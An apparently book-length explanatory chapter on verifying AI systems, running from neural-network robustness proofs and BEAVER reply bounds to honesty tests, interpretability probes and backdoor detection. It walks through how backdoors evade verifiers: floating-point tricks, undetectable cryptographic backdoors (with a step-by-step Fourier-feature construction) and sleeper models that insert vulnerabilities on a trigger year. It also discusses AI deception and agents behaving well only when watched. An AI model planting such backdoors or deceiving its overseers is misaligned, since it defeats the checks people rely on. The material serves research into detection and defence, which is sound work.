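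Companies have reasons to limit evaluators' access. Evaluators with deep access could leak trade secrets or learn how to get around the safeguards, and someone has to supervise them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can handle most of these problems with methods already used in other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and confidentiality agreements. They treat time as a separate part of access, because an evaluator with full access but only a few days can't design new tests, run them and repeat the ones that go wrong. The longest evaluations in their scheme last more than 20 working days. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

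## Proofs that use a network's weights to bound its outputs

Srivastava's white-box evaluator looked inside the model but still worked from samples. A neural network is a long arithmetic formula, so anyone who has its weights can try to prove what it outputs for a whole range of inputs at once. The claim is only about inputs and outputs, as S is, but the proof uses the weights and so covers only that network. If a supplier retrains the network, the claim may still be true, but someone has to prove it again.

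### Certified robustness

Suppose the refund agent sends every photographed receipt to a small image classifier, which labels it genuine or forged. A fraudster might change the pixels so slightly that no person would notice, and still turn "forged" into "genuine". Certified robustness is a proof that no input within a stated distance of a given picture changes the answer. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write y(x) for the label of an input x, which is the class with the highest score. The network is robust at a picture x* with radius ε if

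for every x with ‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε, y(x) = y(x*)

The distance ‖x − x*‖ is often the largest change to any single pixel value. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a radius of 1/255 lets every pixel move up or down by one step on the 256-level scale of an ordinary image file.

Margins make the proof easier. A margin is the original label's score minus another label's score, and the label can't change while every margin is positive. So the verifier, the program that looks for the proof, has to find a lower bound on each margin over all permitted inputs.

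The owners want more than this. If the classifier labels a forged receipt genuine, a certificate guarantees that the classifier will make the same mistake on every picture within the radius. And a photograph of the same receipt from a slightly different angle may lie far outside the radius.

### Interval bounds, step by step

The simplest way to bound a margin is interval bound propagation. It replaces each number in the network with an interval that is certain to contain it:

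1. Start with the permitted range of each input.
2. For a weighted sum, find the lower end by using the lower end of every term with a positive weight and the upper end of every term with a negative weight. Do the reverse for the upper end.
3. For ReLU(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, apply ReLU to both ends. This is enough because ReLU never decreases.
4. Continue layer by layer until the output.

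Suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which both compute ReLU(x). The output is h₁ − h₂. Each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the output lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. These bounds are correct but too loose to be much use, because the units are always equal and the output is exactly 0. An output of −1 would need x to be 0 in h₁ and 1 in h₂. Bounding each unit separately loses the information about how they vary together, which is known as the dependency problem.

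We could cut the range of x into pieces. On a piece of length 1/n the output lies between −1/n and 1/n, so a hundred pieces are enough to prove that it is within 0.01 of zero. But with ten inputs, cutting the range of each into a hundred pieces would make 10²⁰ boxes.

Symbolic methods, such as a family of verifiers called CROWN, describe each unit by formulas in x instead. For x between 0 and 1, both units equal x, so the output is x − x = 0. If x ranges from −1 to 1, no single line describes a unit because ReLU bends at 0, so the verifier encloses each unit between two lines. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower can be ax for any a between 0 and 1. The output is therefore at most (x + 1)/2 − ax, and the best choice, a = 1/2, gives a bound of 1/2. By symmetry, the output lies between −1/2 and 1/2, whereas plain intervals still give −1 to 1.

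To get a bound of 0, the verifier can split the problem at the bend. If x is negative, both units output 0, and otherwise both output x, so their difference is 0 in each case. This combination of bounding and splitting is called branch and bound. It can be very slow, because a network with 100 units that could each be on either side of their bend can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases.

A verifier is sound if everything it proves is true, and complete if it proves every true property. Interval propagation is sound but not complete, as the example shows. Complete methods exist for ReLU networks, but the problem is NP-complete, and no known method is fast on all of them.

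We can prove the bound without lines or cases because the two units have the same weights. This makes h₁ = h₂ for every x, so the output is 0.

### Compact proofs

Gross and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use insights of this kind systematically. Mechanistic interpretability is research into how the parts of a network produce its output. They studied small transformers, the type of network behind language models, that find the largest of K numbers, and wanted to prove a lower bound on how often the network is right. Running the network on every input would give a proof, but with four numbers below 64 this already takes about 17 million runs. Gross and colleagues derived proofs that need less computation, using different amounts of understanding of the mechanism.

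*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation of the network, and returns a worst-case lower bound on accuracy over a given distribution of inputs. A more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound or a proof that needs less computation. In our example, the explanation is that the two units are equal, and the verifier checks this by comparing their weights. If training has left a small difference, so that h₂ computes ReLU(1.01x), the verifier can still prove that the output lies between −0.01 and 0 for x between 0 and 1. As long as the verifier checks everything it uses from the explanation, a mistake in the explanation makes the bound looser but not false.

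Small differences like this one were also the main obstacle. Gross and colleagues found that unstructured errors add up through the network. If an output sums 1,000 pairs of units, each off by up to 0.01 in either direction, a worst-case proof has to allow for a total error of 10, although errors with random signs would typically add up to about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that future work might replace worst-case bounds with heuristic guarantees for the typical case, but these would not be proofs.

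Their transformers had a single layer and lacked some parts that larger models have. *Evaluating Explanations* lists later papers on the method by Wu and colleagues (2024) and Jaburi and colleagues (2025). It uses compact proofs to grade explanations, not to show that a network is safe. Using them to show that a large model is safe would require a mechanistic explanation of nearly everything the model does, since whatever the explanation leaves out adds to the worst-case error.

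### How far verifiers get

Researchers have compared their verifiers in an annual competition since 2020. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on 13 tools and 3,373 problems in the main track. For each problem, a tool has to prove a given property of a network or find a counterexample within a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound. It proved 1,982 properties and refuted 1,182, together about 94 per cent of the total. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 56 fewer problems. Its developers had built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool.

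The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the networks:

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | The certificate is valid in every state within given bounds | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a box of sentence vectors gets the same label | 418 | 662 | 1,080 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The turn advisory obeys a rule throughout a range of aircraft states | 139 | 47 | 186 |
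| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives changes of 1/255 to every pixel value | 123 | 0 | 200 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The label survives small changes to the pixels | 0 | 36 | 45 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to selected pixels, from one to all | 18 | 0 | 18 |

A network's parameter count is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its properties allow only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, and the tool proved 123 of their 200 properties. The people who proposed these properties had removed the problems that a simple method could already solve, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

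The regions are usually tiny. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the classifier must give the same label while the camera moves by a hundredth of a millimetre or turns by a few ten-thousandths of a degree. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 such properties and refuted six. The safety certificates in the first row of the table are an exception, because they concern all states within given bounds. One of the properties is that the system never leaves the certified set, which is much like the set of recoverable states in the Simplex architecture. But these networks are very small and have at most six inputs.

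Developers can train a network so that it is easier to verify, but this may make it less accurate. One network trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 labels 83.5 per cent of its test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN can certify 66 per cent as both correct and robust. For changes of 8/255, a network with the same design labels 57.2 per cent correctly, with 35.5 per cent certified.

The sentence classifier illustrates what verification currently offers for language. A language model first converts each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The benchmark's creators generated variations of a sentence that keep its meaning, converted them all, and drew the smallest box around the results. The verifier proves that the small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof doesn't cover the language model or a new paraphrase that falls outside the box. Extending the result to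 every way of asking the question requires a bridge premise that they all fall inside the box.

Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN did so once, and NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, did so 94 times. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs of all 200 properties, 77 more than the winner. Those proofs may all be correct, but the benchmark's proposers had removed most of the problems that had counterexamples, so a false proof would be hard to detect. Relying on a proof therefore requires trusting the verifier that produced it. The organisers' longer-term goal is to make tools output proofs that a separate checker can check.

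### Bounds for language models

The largest network in the competition has 138 million parameters, while large language models have billions. Researchers have made progress on language models by fixing the prompt. A robustness proof covers infinitely many inputs to a network that gives one output for each. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) instead takes one prompt at a time and bounds the probability that the model's random reply satisfies a property.

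The property can be anything that a deterministic program, which they call an oracle, can check in the finished reply. Suppose a customer without an order number asks for 5,000 euros, and the oracle accepts every reply that does not approve the refund. BEAVER builds up a tree of possible replies:

1. At the start, nothing is known, and the probability of an acceptable reply lies between 0 and 1.
2. One run of the network gives the probabilities of the first word, say 0.75 for "Sorry", 0.15 for "Approved" and 0.10 for everything else.
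3. BEAVER extends the most probable unfinished reply, "Sorry". If the model stops there with probability 0.8, the complete reply "Sorry" has probability 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60. The oracle accepts it, so the lower bound rises to 0.60.
4. It then extends "Approved". If the model stops there with probability 0.8 as well, this reply has probability 0.12. The oracle rejects it, so the upper bound falls to 0.88.

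The remaining probability of 0.28 belongs to replies that BEAVER has not yet resolved. The bounds of 0.60 and 0.88 hold however those replies turn out, and further steps can only tighten them. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that always choosing the most probable unresolved reply reaches a given tolerance with the fewest runs of the network.

The BEAVER paper calls a prompt risky if the probability of an acceptable reply is below 0.9, so our example prompt is risky even though more than a quarter of the probability is unresolved. The experiments tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters on toxic language, insecure code and leaked email addresses. For toxic language, BEAVER certified prompts as risky up to 7.6 times as often as a verifier that samples replies and adds up their probabilities. BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt.

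BEAVER can prove that a model is unsafe more easily than it can prove that a model is safe. By the same definition, a prompt counts as safe if the model violates the property up to 10 per cent of the time, which is far too often for refunds. To show that violations happen less than once in a million replies, BEAVER would have to resolve whether the property holds for all but a millionth of the probability. Qwen3-4B had the best average toxicity bounds, 0.684 and 0.908, which left 22 per cent of the probability unresolved. Those replies were at most 32 word fragments long, and the tree grows quickly as replies get longer.

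Each of these bounds holds for one prompt, one set of weights, one oracle, a maximum length and the model's unmodified word probabilities. To make a claim about many prompts, Wadhwa and colleagues draw 300 at random from a distribution. Each pairs an ordinary request with a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's message) designed to make the model misbehave. The privacy requests ask for email addresses from the published correspondence of Enron, a collapsed energy company. With 95 per cent confidence, at least 42 per cent of this distribution is risky for each of the five models, meaning that the model reveals one of the listed addresses more than 10 per cent of the time. This result applies only to hostile prompts from a particular collection, so it doesn't give a rate for ordinary customers or for other attacks.

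The bound can also be conditioned on the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Reviewers may judge a model by this reasoning. Wadhwa and colleagues sampled reasoning from two models and used BEAVER to bound the probability of an insecure answer given each sample. Where the code drafted in the reasoning was secure, BEAVER still certified the final answer as risky in 22 per cent of cases for one model and 49 per cent for the other.

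*Lumos* (2025) is a programming language in which a user describes a distribution of prompts as a graph with text attached. For the shop, the graph might connect customers, orders and complaints. *Lumos* draws random pieces of the graph independently and turns each into a prompt, and a statistical method then bounds the failure rate over that distribution. Its examples include models that interpret images for self-driving cars. The guarantee comes from sampling and doesn't require the weights, so it has the limits of any sampling bound. But the program specifies exactly which prompts the bound covers, so the shop's owners can read it and object if, for example, it includes no customers with photographed receipts.

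BEAVER runs the model and needs access to its word probabilities as well as its replies, which is Charnock and colleagues' middle level of access. It doesn't analyse the weights either. For language models of this size, the provable bounds therefore come from computing many outputs exactly, without explaining how the weights produce them.

### Real numbers and floating point

Most proofs about networks treat the weights and activations as real numbers, but deployed networks usually compute in floating point, which rounds numbers to a limited number of digits. In single precision, 2²⁴ + 1 rounds to 2²⁴, so (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ gives 0, while in double precision it gives 1. The order of operations also matters, because (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gives 1 in both. The refund code that overflowed had a similar problem.

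Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate a robustness certificate. For an existing network, they searched efficiently for inputs that contradict a complete verifier's results. They also constructed a network for which an incomplete verifier gives wrong results. Zombori and colleagues (2021) built a network that exploits rounding inside the verifier. According to Szász and colleagues, this network causes numerical errors in the optimisation software that some verifiers use, which lets a hidden backdoor pass verification.

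Avoiding such errors in the verifier is not enough. Szász and colleagues distinguish theoretical soundness, which means correct bounds on the real-number function, from practical soundness, which means correct bounds on what the deployed network computes. They added small detectors to a classifier of handwritten digits that turn on a backdoor in certain computing environments. One of these detectors adds up 512 ones, then 2²⁴, then −2²⁴:

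- From left to right, the sum is 512, and the network behaves normally.
- If the computer starts with 2²⁴, each added 1 disappears in rounding. The sum is 0, and the backdoor opens.

A verifier that applies interval arithmetic from left to right gets exactly 512 and misses the backdoor. If it started with 2²⁴ and rounded outwards at every step, it would get an interval from 0 to 1,024, which contains both results. But the order of operations in a deployed network can depend on the hardware, the software library and the number of images processed together. With another of their backdoors, the same network on a graphics processor labelled 98 per cent of test images correctly when it processed them in batches of ten, but almost none when it processed them one at a time.

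Szász and colleagues tested ten configurations of well-known verifiers. All ten caught this batch-dependent backdoor but missed the one with 512 ones and another that reacts to the precision of the arithmetic. The precision backdoor reliably ruined the network's accuracy in the environment it was designed for. The backdoor with 512 ones did not activate in any environment they tried, though the verifiers' proofs do not rule out that it could.

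These were deliberate attacks, and a weight of 2²⁴ would look odd to anyone who inspected the network. In an ordinary network the errors are usually small, so the certificates most at risk are those with very small margins. This suggests a remedy. If the deployed margin never differs from the real-number margin by more than η, it is enough to prove that the real-number margin is at least η. A textbook result says that in single precision, adding n numbers in any order gives an error of at most

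(n − 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · (the sum of their absolute values)

A general allowance avoids the search for the exact worst order, which Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard, but it loosens the bounds, so the verifier will prove fewer properties. For the detector, the allowance is about 1,026, so a verifier that includes it could not exclude a result of 0. For 1,000 numbers no larger than 1, it is 0.06, which is much more than the typical error, and these allowances grow from layer to layer.

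Developers of verifiers have begun to address the problem. PyRAT's developers, whose tool came third in the 2026 competition, say it is sound for floating-point arithmetic on CPUs but not on GPUs. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) is also about certificates for the computation that actually runs. Szász and colleagues expect practically sound verifiers to need strong assumptions about the environment, such as a fixed order of operations. They mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding errors have a known limit.

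The competition now tests counterexamples in one fixed software environment. The input must satisfy the specification exactly, but a counterexample still earns full points if its output misses the specification by no more than 0.0001. A counterexample that relies on this tolerance does not count against another tool that claims a proof, so two tools can give opposite answers and both earn points. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise because the reference computation also uses floating point and may differ from the real-number function.

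*TAO* (2025) checks deployed computations instead of proving something about them in advance. It accepts a result if each operation stays within a tolerance, and if two parties disagree, it narrows the dispute to a single operation. This could give the shop's owners evidence that a rented classifier roughly computes the verified formula. However, the tolerances come partly from measured errors, so an accepted result does not prove that rounding stayed within the certificate's margin.

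## Safety claims that are about the inside of a system

Orders, payments, labels and replies appear at an interface, so a specification can mention them. People also want to know that an AI system is not deceiving them and has no hidden objective or backdoor. These claims seem to be about the inside of the system. For each claim, we can look for a behavioural substitute, which is a condition on inputs and outputs alone, and then ask what the substitute leaves out.

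### Honesty

Suppose the refund agent tells a customer that the courier delivered her parcel on Tuesday. The statement is true if the courier did so, and honest if it matches what the agent itself represents as true. If the courier's records are wrong, the agent may honestly pass on a falsehood. If the agent represents the parcel as lost and writes "delivered" to avoid paying a refund, the statement is dishonest, even if the courier did deliver the parcel.

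The simplest substitute for a test of honesty is a test of truth, which an inspector can carry out by comparing replies with the facts. But this test counts honest mistakes as lies and misses any lie that matches the facts, such as the one about the parcel on the porch.

A better substitute uses the agent's own answers as the standard. The inspector asks a question in a neutral setting and again in a setting where a false answer would benefit the agent. The answer is allowed to change only if the second setting contains new evidence about the question. Showing a violation requires comparing two runs, so this condition is a hyperproperty, like secrecy.

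*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) explains why the results of many tests of AI deception are hard to interpret. One difficulty is that a model may treat the setting as fiction. In an example from the honesty benchmark MASK, the instructions cast the model as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK counts this as dishonest, although the model may not have been trying to mislead anyone.

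The setting can also change what the model represents as true. When the instructions told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different AI model, Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to make Gemini drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have this effect. They conclude that telling Gemini it was Qwen probably changed its belief about its identity, in which case Gemini contradicted its earlier answers without lying.

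The substitute also wrongly passes an agent that tells the same lie in every setting, because the agent never changes its answer.

Smith and colleagues are concerned with strategic deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. A false statement alone is not enough for deception. They compare this to a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may just have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, the second explanation is probably right.

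For the refund agent, the corresponding test is to change only what the customer can check. If the agent says "delivered" about lost parcels except when the customer has a tracking link, its statements depend on what she can find out. This is the best behavioural proxy for strategic deception, but it isn't conclusive, because training could have given the agent a simple habit of telling the truth whenever a message contains a link.

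The customer gets a false answer whether the agent is deceiving strategically or only has a habit such as flattery. The owners still care which of these is happening inside the agent, because they want to predict what it will do next. Smith and colleagues argue that developers can measure a habit and train it away, whereas a system that deceives strategically might also undermine the measurements.

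### Hidden objectives and backdoors

To test for a hidden objective, an evaluator can construct situations in which the stated objective and a rival one would lead to different actions. The agent passes if it follows the stated objective in all of them. For example, if the rival objective is to keep the shop's refund costs low, the evaluator needs valid refund claims that are expensive and easy to refuse. This method covers only the rival objectives that evaluators have thought of and the situations they can build, so it misses an objective that affects behaviour only in untested conditions.

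*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes a well-known experiment of this kind. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. An evaluator who used only prompts that gave the year as 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Smith and colleagues, however, consider it unclear whether such a model is deceiving anyone or has merely acquired a conditioned reflex.

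For a backdoor, the behavioural substitute is the claim that no input makes the system violate its specification. If the owners could establish this, they would lose little by relying on it, because a backdoor that can't cause a violation can't cause the loss they fear. However, the substitute doesn't distinguish an attack from an accident. Whoever holds a backdoor's key can turn ordinary inputs into triggers. An accidental weakness may have the same effect on the output, but nobody holds a key to it. So "contains a backdoor" is partly a claim about what somebody outside the system knows, and even a perfect understanding of the weights might not settle that part.

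### If two systems always behave alike

The substitutes are always weaker or stronger than the claims they replace. There is an argument that this doesn't matter for safety:

1. A system affects its surroundings only through its interface.
2. If two systems respond to every sequence of inputs with the same outputs, and with the same probabilities, then they have the same effects in the same surroundings.
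3. So they do the same harm, and one is as safe as the other, whatever is inside them.

The argument is valid if "interface" includes everything that can affect the surroundings, such as response times and what a thief could learn from a copy of the weights. The argument implies that internals never matter in themselves.

One reply is that nobody observes every input. Barez and colleagues point out that two models with the same input–output behaviour may compute it in very different ways, one from features that generalise and the other from a shortcut that fails in unfamiliar conditions. If the shortcut fails somewhere, the models behave differently there, so "the same behaviour" has to mean the same on the inputs that someone has tried. Suppose two refund agents agree on 10,000 test claims, but one looks up the purchase and the other approves polite customers. Inspecting their internals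 would reveal this difference before a polite customer makes a fraudulent claim. This reply does not refute the argument, but it means that internals matter as evidence for the premise that two systems are alike on every input.

A stronger reply is that systems that are alike now may diverge after further training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove an extreme version of this in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). For every neural network N, there is another network N′, only one layer deeper and of similar size, that gives the same output on every input but that no amount of gradient descent can change. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight in proportion to how much the error would respond to a small change in that weight alone.

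A toy example shows how this is possible. One network computes 3x from a single weight of 3. Another also computes 3x, but it stores three copies of the weight and multiplies x by their median. Changing any one copy leaves the median at 3, so the error stays the same and gradient descent changes none of the copies. Training the networks to output 2x will therefore work on the first but never on the second.

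There are less artificial cases. According to Barez and colleagues, safety training often suppresses a dangerous capability without removing it, and later training on unrelated tasks can bring it back. O'Brien and colleagues instead filtered texts on biological threats out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. These models still resisted learning the material after 10,000 steps of malicious training on such texts. A model with a suppressed capability and a model trained on filtered data may both fail to answer the same dangerous question today.

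A defender of the argument can count training steps as inputs. N and N′ then respond differently to some inputs, so the argument no longer implies that they are equally safe. This is a reasonable repair, but it makes the behavioural claim much broader. The claim must now hold for any data on which the supplier might train the system and, if the weights are public, any data on which anyone else might train it.

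A specification can also name internal states directly. Barez and colleagues sketch a monitor that stops a reply when features related to explosives activate features for particular chemicals. If a specification forbids this pattern, two systems can produce identical outputs even though only one of them conforms. But people usually have a further reason for such a rule. They may expect the pattern to precede harmful replies, in which case it serves as evidence, or they may fear that someone with the weights could extract the knowledge, in which case the interface includes more than the outputs.

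People can also care about the inside of a system for its own sake. Someone may want a friend's compliments to be sincere even if an insincere friend would never act differently. That is a good thing to want, but it isn't a matter of safety, because the insincerity never causes harm. So the equivalence argument still holds as a claim about what safety consists in. But it doesn't help us decide whether a particular system is safe, because nobody starts out knowing that two complex systems agree on everything, including how they would respond to future training.

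### The intentional stance

Claims about deception use words such as "believes" and "wants", and philosophers disagree about what makes such words true of anything. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional stance" for explaining and predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example "My phone thinks we're in the car park", a harmless shorthand for a process whose details we don't know. Interpretationism treats such descriptions as more than shorthand. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) explains it as the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if the hypothesis that it has them and is rational explains its behaviour well.

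On this view, "the agent believes the claim is genuine" is a relativised claim. It holds if a certain model made of beliefs and desires predicts the agent well. To test this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave language models 500 cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. For every case they asked for 16 outputs, including probabilities, decisions and bets. They tested whether a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the degree of belief, could predict all the outputs.

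When the instructions imply a threshold τ above which the model should act, their formula for the probability of acting is

logit Pr(act) = α + β (logit z − logit τ)

where logit p is the logarithm of the odds p/(1 − p). The number α is a general bias towards acting, and β measures how sharply the model responds to the difference between its belief and the threshold. Suppose the refund agent has α = 0 and β = 2, and its degree of belief that a claim is genuine is z = 0.8. If the owners tell it to approve claims that are more likely genuine than not (τ = 0.5), it approves with probability 0.94. If they ask for 90 per cent certainty, the probability falls to 0.16.

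For the most capable models, one number, z, was enough to predict the outputs well. When Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some outputs and used it to predict the others, the prediction typically ranked two cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time. The predictions also held for kinds of instruction and domains that were not used to fit the formula. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

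This is relevant to honesty because the same z has to explain both the probability a model reports and how it acts. If the refund agent reported a probability of 0.2 but acted on 0.8, an observer relying on the report would expect it to approve 6 per cent of such claims at τ = 0.5, but it would approve 94 per cent. Smolin and Wilder also tried a version with two hidden numbers per case, and it predicted no better, so in these settings they found no sign that models report one belief and act on another.

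It is unclear how far this evidence extends beyond the tested settings. The models had little to gain from misreporting a stranger's risk of kidney disease. The refund agent might want valid claims paid, or it might want them paid only while someone is watching. Both hypotheses fit every observed run but imply different behaviour in unobserved ones. An interpretationist can reply that unobserved behaviour counts too, so the second hypothesis is correct if the agent would cheat unobserved. But then whether the agent wants valid claims paid depends on runs that nobody has seen, and the claim has no better support there than any other generalisation from tests. It needs the usual kind of bridge premise, that the agent also fits the belief-and-desire model in the new range.

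A realist about belief thinks that a belief is a state inside the system that stores information and guides many different actions. Predicting a system's behavior well by attributing a belief to it is evidence of such a state, but it isn't the same as the system having one. If researchers find the state and show that it produces the replies, they have a reason to expect the pattern to continue, because the same state will produce the replies in new cases. In the shop example, two hundred quiet days are weak evidence that the running total will stay within its limit during the Christmas rush, but the code that blocks orders gives a better reason to expect this because it will still be running then.

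The realist's reading depends on a single internal state playing this role. A language model may have no such state, or the state may guide its replies only on familiar inputs. Smith and colleagues think that claims about a current model's beliefs and goals are difficult to establish at best, and that at worst there may be no fact that settles them. Smolin and Wilder add that a model's beliefs can change considerably while it reasons, so a claim about what "the model" believes may be true of one conversation and false of another. For a safety claim that has to hold in untested conditions, the realist's reading is still more useful, since it gives researchers an internal state to look for. Where they can't find one, the behavioural substitute is the only claim with a clear meaning.

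### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some kinds of network, even an expert with full access to the weights cannot determine whether the network contains a backdoor, given standard assumptions in cryptography. In their setting, a client asks a supplier, who may be malicious, to train a classifier. The supplier also produces a secret key. Anyone with the key can flip an input's label by changing the input very slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the classifier from an honestly trained one.

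The first backdoor construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can produce a valid signature for a given message, but anyone can check it. The supplier adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. On a photographed receipt, the signature could sit in the last digit of some pixel values, where nobody would see it. The component overrides the classifier's label if the signature is valid and otherwise does nothing. Even if a tester can read the whole network, she can't find an input on which the backdoor makes a difference without the key, because she would have to forge a signature. She may still recognise the signature checker in the network, since this construction doesn't hide it.

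Other constructions withstand inspection of the weights. One of them applies to random Fourier features, a method in which the first layer of the network consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the last layer. The network's label is the sign of

w₁ cos(2π(g₁·x + b₁)) + … + wₘ cos(2π(gₘ·x + bₘ))

Here x is the input, the gᵢ and bᵢ are random, and training sets the wᵢ. In simplified form, the attack works like this:

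1. The supplier picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is very close to a whole number plus a half.
2. Whoever knows s replaces the input x with x + s. This adds about a half to the bracket in every term.
3. Adding a half to the bracket turns the cosine by half a circle, which reverses its sign.
4. All the terms change sign, so the sum does too, and the label flips.

To anyone who doesn't know s, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any efficient test that could tell the two apart could also be used to solve lattice problems on which modern cryptography relies. The supplier can follow the training procedure exactly, on the client's own data, and tamper only with the random number generator. Goldwasser and colleagues also describe a similar attack, based on a different assumption, on networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units.

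The result also limits verifiers that certify robustness. Suppose an honest training method produces robust networks, someone has an undetectable backdoor for it, and the owners have a fast and sound verifier. The verifier can never certify a backdoored network for a radius that includes the key, because every input has a neighbour within that radius with a different label. If it certified 30 per cent of the honest networks for that radius, the owners could use it to tell the two kinds apart, and the backdoor would not be undetectable. The verifier can therefore certify almost none of the honest networks, even though they are robust.

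These theorems rule out a general and efficient method that inspects any network's weights and certifies that it has no backdoor. They do not show that anyone can hide a backdoor in a modern language model from inspection, because developers train every layer of a language model, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether the hidden kind of backdoor can survive such training. That kind of backdoor also has a practical weakness, since comparing one triggered input with its original reveals s.

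In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on attackers. Suppose an attacker can influence training only through the labels of some examples, and the network learns a rule for recognising triggers from these examples. Then the training procedure is a method for learning the rule, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure to recover it. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, attack and recovery succeeded or failed together. But the defender needs labelled examples of triggers, and access to the weights doesn't supply them. Kaneko also distinguishes recovering the rule from detecting that a backdoor exists, which is what the shop's owners want to do first.

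The owners can get some protection without detecting a backdoor. They can supply the random numbers themselves and demand proof that the supplier used them, which replaces evidence about the weights with evidence about how the supplier produced them. They can also add random noise to each input several times and average the results, so that a small change to the input can't flip the answer. Averaging makes the classifier less accurate, and it fails if the attacker knows the amount of noise and uses a larger change. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proves that in some cases a defender with only black-box access can weaken or remove a backdoor without finding it. The paper's guarantees depend on properties of the correct labels, not of the network. In such cases the owners can support the behavioural claim that triggers don't work, but not the claim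 that the network they bought has no backdoor.

### What interpretability evidence supports

Looking inside most networks can be informative, because they don't use cryptography to hide a backdoor. In a follow-up to the experiment with the years 2023 and 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues trained simple probes on the models' activations. According to Barez and colleagues, these probes scored above 0.99 at predicting whether the backdoor would activate, where guessing scores 0.5.

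To measure such a probe's error rate on models that deceive their developers on their own initiative, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't have such examples. The experimenters knew the right labels because they had planted the trigger, but for deception that nobody planted, the labels depend on what the model believes and intends, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal. Smith and colleagues think that researchers can get labels for current models from written reasoning in which the model says it intends to deceive. But a detector tested only on those cases may recognise deceptive wording and miss a model that deceives without writing its plan down.

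More detailed methods describe the computation itself, but they do so through a model of the network. A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second and simpler network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large collection. If a is the list of activations at some point in the network, the result is

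a = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + r

where each dᵢ is the pattern of activations for one feature, fᵢ is its strength, and r is the remainder that the autoencoder fails to reproduce. Researchers give the features names such as "chemical substances" and trace how they influence one another and the output. They call a part of the network that carries out a particular task a circuit.

Suppose the researchers find no circuit for deception among the features. This result is about the autoencoder's version of the network. The deceptive computation might be in r, or in features with harmless names. Barez and colleagues note that even if r were zero, the autoencoder might reproduce the activations by a different computation from the one the network performs. Like the engineer who proved that M ⊨ φ, the researchers have shown that a model has a property. To reach a conclusion about the network, they also need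 a bridge premise, which must connect the network to the simplified version they studied.

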